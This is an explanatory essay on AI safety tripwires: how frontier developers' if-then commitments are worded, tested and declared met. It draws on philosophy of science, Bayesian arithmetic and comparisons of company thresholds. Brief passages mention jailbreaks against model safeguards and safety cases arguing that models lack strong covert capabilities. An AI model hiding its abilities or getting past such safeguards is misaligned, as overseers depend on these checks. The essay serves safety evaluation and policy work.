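# Designing AI safety tripwires whose trigger conditions can realistically be met

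## The parts of a safety tripwire

A safety tripwire consists of a condition stated in advance and the action promised if an AI system meets it. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish their tripwires in policies called safety frameworks. A typical entry describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems. It commits the company to strengthen protections or hold the model back once a model has that ability. Companies began doing this in 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached one of their own important thresholds, so there are now real cases by which to judge the practice.

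A tripwire's trigger condition states what somebody must observe, or judge to be true, before the action is required. The condition gets most of the attention, but somebody also has to test for it and decide whether the result meets it, and the action needs a deadline. Any of these parts can fail even if the others work.

### One commitment taken apart

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea in its first year, gave a full example in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute. He used the term "if-then commitment" for a developer's promise that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if it needs time to add them. In his example, a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, so its developer must ensure that ordinary users can't easily get that help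 from it.

The one-sentence version leaves much undecided. In the longer version, the condition is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Most of the figures are in the endnotes. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance is, for instance, more than 10 per cent. "Catastrophically damaging" has no exact definition, but one point of reference is Covid-19, with its 7 to 13 million excess deaths. If a company copied the main sentence without the endnotes, its promise would sound just as firm, but nobody could hold the company to it.

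The next step is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. The ideal evaluation here would give determined novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to build and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so the primer proposes substitutes. One is laboratory work on a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, but this is slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat program, to learn which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. The cheapest option is a set of questions on chemistry and biology, and developers mostly ran simple tests of this sort in 2024.

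Answering questions is far easier than coaching a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that answers badly is therefore probably not dangerous as a weapons adviser, but a good score proves very little. For models that pass the easy tests, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests a developer could practically run. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no practical test left to show that. The paper recommends that the developer then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

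Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. A model that looks incapable under one prompt may succeed with a better prompt, further training, or more tools. If testers try less hard than a determined attacker would, they can report that a model hasn't met the trigger condition when it has.

The company itself then usually judges the evidence. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, an internal "governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Informed judges can disagree. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk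 of catastrophe. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had not declared it crossed.

The deadline for action is easy to overlook. Protections against theft and misuse can take a long time to build, so a promise to have them ready when a model becomes dangerous can be kept only if the warning comes early enough. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore proposes a buffer, with action due when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

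A tripwire's deadline can leave a developer little time to put safeguards in place, as OpenAI found in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at its highest level, Critical, even during development. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. (To rule out a capability is to show with high confidence that a model lacks it.) OpenAI based this conclusion on expert assessments and on evaluations from the previous few days. It introduced stricter security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, which means that some work had been going on without them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the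 threshold. The tripwire worked fairly well, in that OpenAI noticed that Astra might be at the Critical level and told the public within a day, but some of the safeguards that were due immediately were not yet in place.

A company can also keep a tripwire's condition but change the response to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has thresholds, but it separates the plans that the company expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.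 This is a serious argument, and Karnofsky had allowed for "escape clauses" on similar grounds. But a tripwire can now go off on time and produce a much milder response than readers of the earlier policy would have expected.

The first major case under the new version came within months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. The company's plan for that threshold includes ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical development work, systematic checks on how its models behave, and published risk reports. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures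 could keep up.

Some safety policies lack one or more of these parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven stated an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities in testing.

### Thresholds, red lines and defeaters

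Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use it. They also protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who obtains them may be able to undo the refusal training. Users have found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, so developers employ red teams to attack the safeguards before others do.

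A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

Ability is a proxy for the harm people fear. A risk threshold limits that harm directly, by combining its likelihood and severity. Karnofsky used a rough risk threshold to choose his tripwires. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Model tests don't measure these likelihoods, so someone has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

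A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is much easier to check but only loosely tied to danger. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

A capability threshold lets a developer continue if it adds good enough safeguards. A red line is a limit on what an AI system may do or be used for, whatever the safeguards. Company frameworks consist mostly of capability thresholds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to a red line in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he proposes that legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems build ever more capable successors.

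The last kind of condition concerns an argument. A developer that wants to release a dangerous model behind safeguards has to show that the safeguards are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's framework calls for one when a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an argument of this form about misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The first of the argument's eight numbered claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the seventh is that Anthropic's analysis of the possible threats is sufficient.

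A defeater is a reason that, if true, would refute a claim in a safety case or remove the support for it. Anthropic lists a possible defeater among its limitations, which is that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Good evidence of this would defeat the first claim. If the developer has also promised what it will do on finding such evidence, the defeater works as a trigger condition. Under a similar rule, Google DeepMind reassesses a new version of a released model if the version has meaningfully greater capabilities and the company believes these "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the risk.

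### From company policy to law

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The first version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* is dated 17 May 2024.

Also in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to monitor how close their models came to those thresholds. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

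The early frameworks gave little explanation for their choice of thresholds. Karnofsky tried to fill this gap in December 2024 by proposing criteria for "tripwire capabilities". In his view, a good tripwire capability has a plausible path to very great harm and might emerge relatively soon. The protections it requires must be hard enough to build that they need advance preparation, and its description must be clear enough to guide the design of a limit eval. He offered six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He presented them as a sketch to start a debate about where the thresholds should be.

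Thresholds later gained legal standing. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. The model must not yet have reached at least one of these tiers, so there is always another threshold ahead of it. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Both let developers choose where to set their thresholds.

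The companies have kept these duties partly separate from their older promises. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit the two sets of rules, but calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

### The frameworks now in force

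Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and belongs to the third generation, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February. The company writes there that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe.

OpenAI's is version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical level. A replacement is on the way. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company began the rewrite after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold. (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models; OpenAI has said that Astra played no part in the breach.)

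The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) are "critical capability levels". Each has a lower "alert threshold", meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Version 3.1 added "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but less than severe.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they word it differently. Anthropic's is met when the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic based its November declaration on what it expected from future models. Google DeepMind's first level applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress already running substantially faster than in the past. A developer could apply Google DeepMind's wording honestly and still declare the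 crossing only after the acceleration had begun.

A trigger condition is reachable if, in the dangerous situation it was written for, a model would probably meet it, someone would notice, and someone would declare it met in time to act.

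## Falsifiable in principle and falsifiable in practice

A trigger condition that nobody could declare met is like a scientific theory that no observation could count against. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, studied theories of this kind, and his work helps explain the problem with the condition. The comparison needs some care, because a theory is a claim about the world, while a tripwire is a promise to act if its condition is met.

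### What Popper asked of a theory

In 1919, Popper wondered why Einstein's theory of gravitation seemed so unlike the psychology of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, explains the difference by imagining two men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other gives his life trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both by feelings of inferiority, which made the first man need to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory could account for both just as easily. Popper came to see it as a weakness that these theories always fitted, though their admirers thought it a great strength. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so it could have been refuted if astronomers photographing the stars during an eclipse had found no such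 effect.

Popper's exact definition is in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*. It uses "basic statements", which describe possible observations and may be true or false. A theory is falsifiable if it divides all possible basic statements into those it contradicts and those it permits, and neither class is empty. The statements it contradicts are its potential falsifiers. In *Realism and the Aim of Science*, Popper (1996) gives the example of the theory that all swans are white. One of its potential falsifiers is the statement that a black swan stood in front of a certain statue in Vienna on the morning of 16 May 1934. The definition only requires that someone could conceivably have seen such a swan, so the theory is falsifiable even though no such swan stood there.

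A stubborn defender of the claim that all swans are white can still avoid refutation by replying that a black swan isn't a swan, because whiteness is essential to swans. Popper therefore wants anyone who calls a theory scientific to describe at least some of the observations that would make them give it up. In a footnote on psychoanalysis he adds that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", because analysts interpret what patients say in light of the theory and so will tend to find that it fits.

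A tripwire is meant to test a company's view that its model has not reached a dangerous level. The trigger condition specifies the observations that would refute this view, and the company commits to a response if somebody makes them. Popper complained that astrologers made their predictions so vague that they could hardly fail. A condition such as "severe risk" protects the company's view in the same way, because almost any test result can be described as less than severe.

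### Testable on paper and testable in time

Popper later separated two meanings of "falsifiable" that his critics had confused. In the logical sense, a theory is falsifiable if at least one conceivable observation contradicts it. In the other sense, a theory is falsifiable if an experiment could prove conclusively that it is false. Popper argues that no empirical theory is falsifiable in this second sense, because its defenders can always find some way to avoid that conclusion.

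Neither meaning covers whether anyone can run the test. Popper mentions this only in passing, writing that logical falsifiability "does not mean that a falsification can in practice be carried out", but it is the main question for a tripwire. Testing a condition in practice requires much less than conclusive proof but more than a conceivable observation. People must be able to make the observation and accept it while the promised action would still help.

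In Karnofsky's weapons example, a novice who released a working weapon on a model's advice would meet the condition, but the catastrophe would already have happened. The condition is therefore testable only in principle until someone chooses a substitute test and specifies what result would count as meeting the condition.

Scientists can also take their time. Popper writes that they often take a long time to accept a falsification, and usually wait until they have a better theory. He also gives an example of a quick response. When two of Ernest Rutherford's students shot alpha particles at thin gold leaf, about one in 20,000 bounced back. This did not strictly disprove the existing model of the atom, but Rutherford and others decided that they needed a new one. A ten-year delay would have slowed physics, but an AI developer that delays may be running a dangerous model in the meantime.

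The standard of evidence should differ too. Popper treats a theory as falsified only when researchers find a reproducible effect that contradicts it, and disregards a few stray observations. This standard is probably too strict for dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, points out that a model's best score may deserve more weight than its average, because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm.

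Popper holds that nobody can refute a statement which says only that something exists. His example is the claim that there is a ceremony whose exact performance forces the devil to appear. If someone performs the ceremony and no devil comes, perhaps they left out an essential detail. The claim that a model has a dangerous ability is similar, since it means that some prompt, tool or further training would bring the ability out. One success proves the claim, but no number of failures refutes it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, reach a similar conclusion from the practice of testing, which is that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. They add that testers may still be able to judge the risk of human misuse if they are better than the attackers at drawing out a model's abilities.

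So the wording of a condition matters a good deal. If a company has to act only when tests demonstrate an ability, it can carry on until somebody finds a way to elicit that ability. A lack of evidence is enough to trigger the tripwire if the company must instead act unless it can rule the ability out, as OpenAI treated its Critical cyber threshold in August.

### Blaming the test

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already found a reason why a single experiment rarely settles anything. His *Physical Theory and Experiment* discusses Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. But the prediction also relied on assumptions about the forces that act on a projectile inside water or glass, and physicists committed to the theory could have kept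 the projectiles and changed those assumptions instead. The experiment shows that at least one assumption in the group is wrong, but not which one.

A capability evaluation score above the threshold counts against the view that the model is safe only if the questions had not leaked into its training data, the graders marked correctly, and the tasks resemble the real ones closely enough. A company with an unwelcome result can dispute any of these conditions, and sometimes it will be right. Relying on a low score assumes that the testers got the model to show its full ability.

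No wording can get rid of this problem, but rules can limit the damage. Popper's rules in *Falsifiability* allow a defender to add an assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute. If the defender changes a definition, everyone must examine the theory as if it were new. A result that others can repeat stands until somebody produces a counter-experiment. A developer could adopt much the same rules by stating before testing which objections to a result it will accept, what check would establish them, and that the result stands until the check is complete.

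Forbidding every attempt to rescue a theory from contrary evidence would be wrong. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, recalls a nineteenth-century theory that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Careful chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, which seemed to refute it. A defender could reply that the purified gas wasn't a pure element. That sounds like a feeble excuse, but the theory eventually prevailed.

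Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who set out to improve on Popper, judges a change made to rescue a theory by what it adds. The change is "progressive" if the new theory rules out more than the old one and some of its new predictions come true. It is "degenerating" if it merely redescribes the result that conflicted with the old theory. Lakatos gives a comic example of a change Popper would forbid, a theory that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen.

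Suppose a model crosses a threshold and the developer says the test was too easy. The developer can legitimately switch to a harder test if it states what score would count and then runs the test at once, because the model could still meet the new condition. If the developer only moves the threshold to just above the model's score, it has made another exception for its model.

A tripwire's action should go ahead while people are still arguing about the test. Lakatos thinks scientists should keep a refuted theory until they have a better one, and this has some value, because scientists who abandon a theory too early never learn how strong it is. Clinging to the view that a model is safe has no such benefit, and other people bear the risk.

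### What it takes to pass a test

A company more often wants to use a test result to support a claim than to refute one, for example to show that its model did not cross the line. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics at Virginia Tech, has worked out when such a result counts as evidence. Under her severity requirement, we have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that C has passed "a test that would probably have found C flawed, just if it is" (Mayo 2024). The severity of the test is the probability that it would have found the flaw if C were flawed.

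Mayo (2004) puts the same idea in terms of errors. Finding no error indicates that there is none only if the test would very probably have detected one. A poor score on a set of biology questions is good evidence that a model has not crossed a tripwire's threshold if a model that could coach a novice through making a weapon would almost certainly have done well on them. If such a model might easily have done badly too, for instance because the testers used a clumsy prompt, the poor score is weak evidence.

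It can be hard to say how severe a test was. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo gives no general method for working out how probable a result is when the hypothesis is false. This matters for tripwires because a model can cross the line in many ways. It may be only just over the line or far beyond it, and its ability may appear readily or only after weeks of further training. A test can be severe for some of these cases and useless for others, so a developer that calls its test severe should say which of them it would catch.

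### The empty promise

These ideas support a short argument against tripwires that cannot go off:

1. A conditional promise requires action only once somebody declares its condition met.
2. If nobody could declare this in time, the company keeps its promise whatever its models can do.
3. A promise that the company keeps whatever its models can do gives no protection.
4. Nor is it any evidence of safety that such a tripwire has never gone off.

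Strictly speaking, the premise about declaration is false. A company that promises to act if its model can do something dangerous must act as soon as the model can do it, so it may have broken its promise without realising. But people don't act on a duty they don't know they have, and outsiders can't hold them to it, so in practice the premise is close to the truth. It applies less to duties that need no declaration, such as testing at fixed intervals or publishing the results. Those duties bind the company from the first day, and outsiders can see if it breaks them.

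A company breaks a promise of the form "if A, then B" when A holds and it fails to do B. If nobody can ever establish A, nobody can ever establish a breach, just as nobody can refute a theory without potential falsifiers. But most real tripwires have at least a small chance of going off, and Popper likewise allowed for degrees of testability. A better argument is that a promise is worth less the less likely it is that someone will declare its condition met in time. The original argument also overlooks companies that keep the letter of their promise but defeat its purpose by avoiding the one test that might meet its condition.

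The claim that an unreachable tripwire gives no protection is more open to dispute, because a tripwire can be useful without being triggered. A company may build safeguards early so that crossing the threshold does not delay a release, or it may decide not to train for the relevant ability at all. A tripwire can also inform outsiders. STREAM asks developers to predict when one of their models might reach a threshold, so that others have time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluations can serve as shared reference points in debates about regulation.

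Not every line has these benefits, however. A company has little reason to prepare for crossing a line if it knows that nobody will ever declare it crossed. A forecast also needs something to measure, so "our next model may score 70 per cent on this test" is more useful to a government than "our next model may come closer to severe risk". A measurable line can therefore be worth having even if it is unlikely to be triggered in time, provided that somebody takes the measurements and publishes them.

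A line may also be distant because the danger is distant. Popper's example of a falsifiable claim that has never failed is Einstein's principle that inertial and gravitational mass are proportional. Many conceivable observations would contradict it, and physicists have looked for them in increasingly refined experiments without success. A tripwire for an ability that no model yet has may be in the same position, since it has never gone off but would if the ability appeared. A tripwire's record of alarms is therefore a poor guide to its quality. The better test is whether a model that became dangerous would reach the line before it could do the harm. If it would not, the line is too high, even if such a model is a long way off.

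A precise line is easier to correct than a vague one, because nobody can point to a case that a vague line got wrong. Critics can also object that any precise line will be wrong in some cases. Karnofsky's figure of a 10 per cent chance of success puts 9 per cent and 11 per cent on opposite sides, and no evidence could justify treating them so differently. But a vague line has the same trouble with borderline cases. A developer can set a precise line somewhat below the level it fears, so that most mistakes cause some delay, and then adjust the line openly as it learns more.

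### What silence is worth

The argument's last claim, that silence is no evidence of safety, can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose a new model has a 30 per cent chance of having crossed a dangerous line, and the tripwire gives false alarms for 2 per cent of models that have not crossed it. Among 1,000 such models, 300 have crossed the line and 700 have not.

If the tripwire detects only 20 per cent of crossings, it misses 240 of the 300. It also gives 14 false alarms in the 700 cases without a crossing and stays silent in the other 686. Crossings therefore make up 240 of the 926 silent cases, so silence lowers the chance of a crossing only from 30 per cent to about 26 per cent. If the tripwire detects 90 per cent of crossings, it misses only 30, and silence lowers the chance to about 4 per cent (30 of 716).

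In general, if *p* is the prior chance of a crossing, *d* the share of crossings that the tripwire detects and *f* the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

chance of a crossing after silence = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With *p* at 30 per cent and *f* at 2 per cent, the results are:

| Share of crossings detected | Chance of a crossing after silence | Chance of a crossing after an alarm |
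|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% | 81% |
| 60% | 15% | 93% |
| 90% | 4% | 95% |
| 98% | 1% | 95% |

In the top row, the tripwire goes off equally often whether or not a model has crossed the threshold, so neither an alarm nor silence is evidence either way. The argument's last claim is exactly true in that row, and nearly true when the tripwire detects 20 per cent of crossings. Silence halves the estimated risk that a model has crossed only when the tripwire detects about 60 per cent of crossings.

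A tripwire that detects 20 per cent of crossings looks much better when judged by its alarms, since four out of five are genuine. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) measures the strength of a test by its "leverage", which is its detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. The weak tripwire has a respectable leverage of 10, but this figure only describes how much evidence an alarm provides. The evidence from silence depends on how often the tripwire stays silent when a model has crossed the threshold compared with when it has not. Those rates are 80 and 98 per cent, which are too close for silence to show much.

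Repeating the test helps only if the misses are independent. If they are, five silent results from the weak tripwire would lower the probability of a crossing to about 13 per cent. If the test leaves out the skill that makes the model dangerous, all five runs will miss the crossing for the same reason, and the probability will stay near 26 per cent.

Mayo would object to some of this. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones, and the table is about probability. Mayo (2025) also criticises the Bayes factor, a common Bayesian tool that compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. The Bayes factor does not reflect changes in procedure that alter a test's error rates, such as deciding when to stop collecting data after seeing the results. A developer could make this kind of change by adjusting its test until a model scores below the line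 and then reporting only the last run. The calculations above avoid the objection only if the detection rate describes the whole procedure, including the unreported runs.

The percentages here are invented, and a developer would struggle to replace them with real ones because there have been few confirmed crossings to estimate a detection rate from. But a company that cites an untriggered tripwire as reassurance is assuming that the detection rate is high, and it should explain why.

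### Saying beforehand what would change the conclusion

One of STREAM's 28 criteria applies Popper's demand to developers. A report on a model should state what evidence could have "falsified" its conclusions about the model's capabilities and risk. At a minimum, the developer must say which results would have changed its conclusions. If it concluded that a model was below a threshold because the model did badly on easy tests, it must say what results would have put the model above the threshold. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. McCaslin and colleagues hope that registration will discourage developers from changing their standards after they see the results.

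They illustrate the rule with an imaginary developer that sends its conditions to the British and American government testing bodies before it begins. It will raise the model's risk tier if at least three of five findings hold:

- the model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical and biological benchmarks
- it raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points
- red teams get past its safeguards at least 40 per cent of the time
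- internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios
- more than half of an expert panel thinks that a safe release needs stronger safeguards

This is a great improvement on "severe risk", because testers could obtain all of these findings and an outsider could count them. But the counting rule is questionable. A model that beat the experts on every benchmark and raised novices' success by 60 points would meet only two of the conditions, and would stay in the lower tier if it narrowly missed the others. STREAM would not penalise the developer for that, since it grades how well a developer reports its tests and leaves the quality of the tests to others. It also lets developers change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change.

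That last allowance is a weak point according to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), which argues that registration does not help readers judge how severe a test was, either in Popper's sense or when researchers may depart from their plan. The criticism is fair about severity, because registering a badly designed test does not improve it. But registration has a simpler use for a tripwire, which is to create a dated record of the condition. If the company later applies a different condition, outsiders can see the change and ask why.

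Developers often publish much less than STREAM asks for. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) report that developers who say outside testers found no dangerous help "above threshold" almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. They propose that a scientific paper should not claim a model is below a threshold based on materials the developer cannot show even to confidential reviewers. Their proposal makes sense because readers who know nothing about a test can't tell whether it would detect 20 per cent of crossings or 90 per cent.

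### The definition of a reachable condition

Like severity and the detection rate, reachability concerns what would happen if a model really were dangerous, but it covers more than the test. The model has to meet the condition, somebody has to notice that it has, and somebody has to declare it in time. The probabilities of these steps multiply, so if each has an 80 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain works only about half the time. For the chain to work 90 per cent of the time, each step needs a chance of about 97 per cent.

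A useful tripwire condition must have a low false alarm rate as well as being reachable. Every model would meet the condition "can answer a question about chemistry", for example, so a company would soon learn to ignore the alarms. How likely the chain should be to work depends on the harm at stake, but a chain with less than an even chance of working should not be described as one that will "probably" work.

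A tripwire's trigger condition is reachable if, supposing the danger it is meant to guard against were real, a model would probably meet the condition, someone would notice, and someone with the authority to do so would declare it met in time for the promised action to prevent the harm.

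## Turning vague thresholds into measurable ones

A company's staff can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model "significantly" helps a novice make a biological weapon. More testing won't settle this, because they disagree about what the word means. Most published thresholds depend on a similarly vague word. A company that can't say what would meet its threshold is unlikely to declare in time that a model has met it.

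### What makes a wording vague

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, most philosophers think that borderline cases make a term vague. A man 180 centimetres tall is a borderline case of "tall", even if everyone knows his exact height. People disagree about such cases, and even one person's answers can be inconsistent, as in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example of whether an elevator counts as a vehicle. So the same evidence could trigger a vague tripwire or fail to, depending on who assesses it and when.

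A vague threshold poses a different problem from one that is hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry could settle, from the much more common cases that are unknowable only by some particular means. An expensive trial could closely estimate how many novices out of a hundred would succeed with a model's help, but it couldn't determine whether 12 extra successes amount to "significant" help. Even if a company pays for a better test, the threshold stays vague until somebody decides how many extra successes count as significant.

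The word "significant" is ambiguous as well as vague, because it has two distinct meanings. Statisticians call a result significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, however small the effect. Most other people mean that the effect is large enough to matter. A gain of two percentage points could be statistically significant in a trial with thousands of people, while a gain of twenty points might not be in a trial with twenty. Stating which meaning is intended removes the ambiguity, but "large enough to matter" is still vague.

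A broad threshold is usually less of a problem than a vague one. The term "member state of the United Nations" covers nearly 200 very different countries but has hardly any borderline cases. A threshold that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together may be too broad for a single test, but that doesn't make it vague.

### How small steps defeat a vague line

Vague words lead to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* traces it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts from a million grains of sand, which obviously make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

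AI models can improve through a similar series of small steps. Suppose 5 per cent of novices can complete some difficult laboratory task with the online tools of 2023, and each new model raises that share by four percentage points. The company releases each model because a four-point increase hardly seems significant. By the tenth release, 45 per cent of novices succeed, yet no single release appeared to cross the threshold. This can happen without any dishonesty if the company compares each model only with the one before it.

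The condition needs both a number and a fixed baseline. If the company replaces "significantly" with "by at least 25 percentage points" but still compares each model with the previous one, none of the ten releases meets the condition. If it compares every model with the tools of 2023 but keeps "significantly", people will probably agree about the first and tenth releases but argue about several in between. With both changes, the seventh release is the first to meet the condition, at 28 points above the 2023 level. The choice of 25 points may be somewhat arbitrary, but anyone who does the calculation will pick the same release.

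Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that comparing new models only with existing ones is a "slippery slope". They are especially worried about models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't withdraw such a model after finding that it is too risky.

### The words that carry current thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares how six members of the Forum, an industry body, worded their biological thresholds in May 2025. Their core idea was nearly the same, namely that a model crosses the line if it greatly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. The details varied more:

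| Company | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | "Material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon "reliably" | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly assist", with a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated |
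| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to "consistently execute" complex laboratory work | Currently available resources |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Not stated |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |

"Uplift" means the ability a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it. Five of the six companies describe the amount as "material", "meaningful" or "significant". The Forum acknowledges that this leaves each developer to judge how much uplift is too much and makes comparisons between companies difficult. Meta's wording comes closest to something a tester could observe because it names a result that people achieve, but it still needs a figure for "consistently".

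The baselines in the last column matter as much as the adverbs. Anthropic and OpenAI chose baselines two years apart, so the same model could provide more uplift by one company's standard than by the other's. The Forum acknowledges that a fixed year keeps real increases in ability visible as everyone's tools improve, but thinks it may prove too inflexible in the long run and leaves the choice of baseline open.

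In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) suggests that standards bodies define "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that make up a dangerous one, and that companies adopt these definitions in their frameworks. Outsiders could then compare companies. This would help most if the standard also set a threshold for each ability, since companies could agree on the name of an ability and still disagree about how much of it is "meaningful".

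### Twelve frameworks scored

Biological thresholds are among the more developed parts of these policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the full frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They scored each company on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale ran from 0 per cent (not mentioned) to 100 per cent (fulfilled to the highest possible standard), and phrases like "we may consider" received lower scores than firm commitments. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

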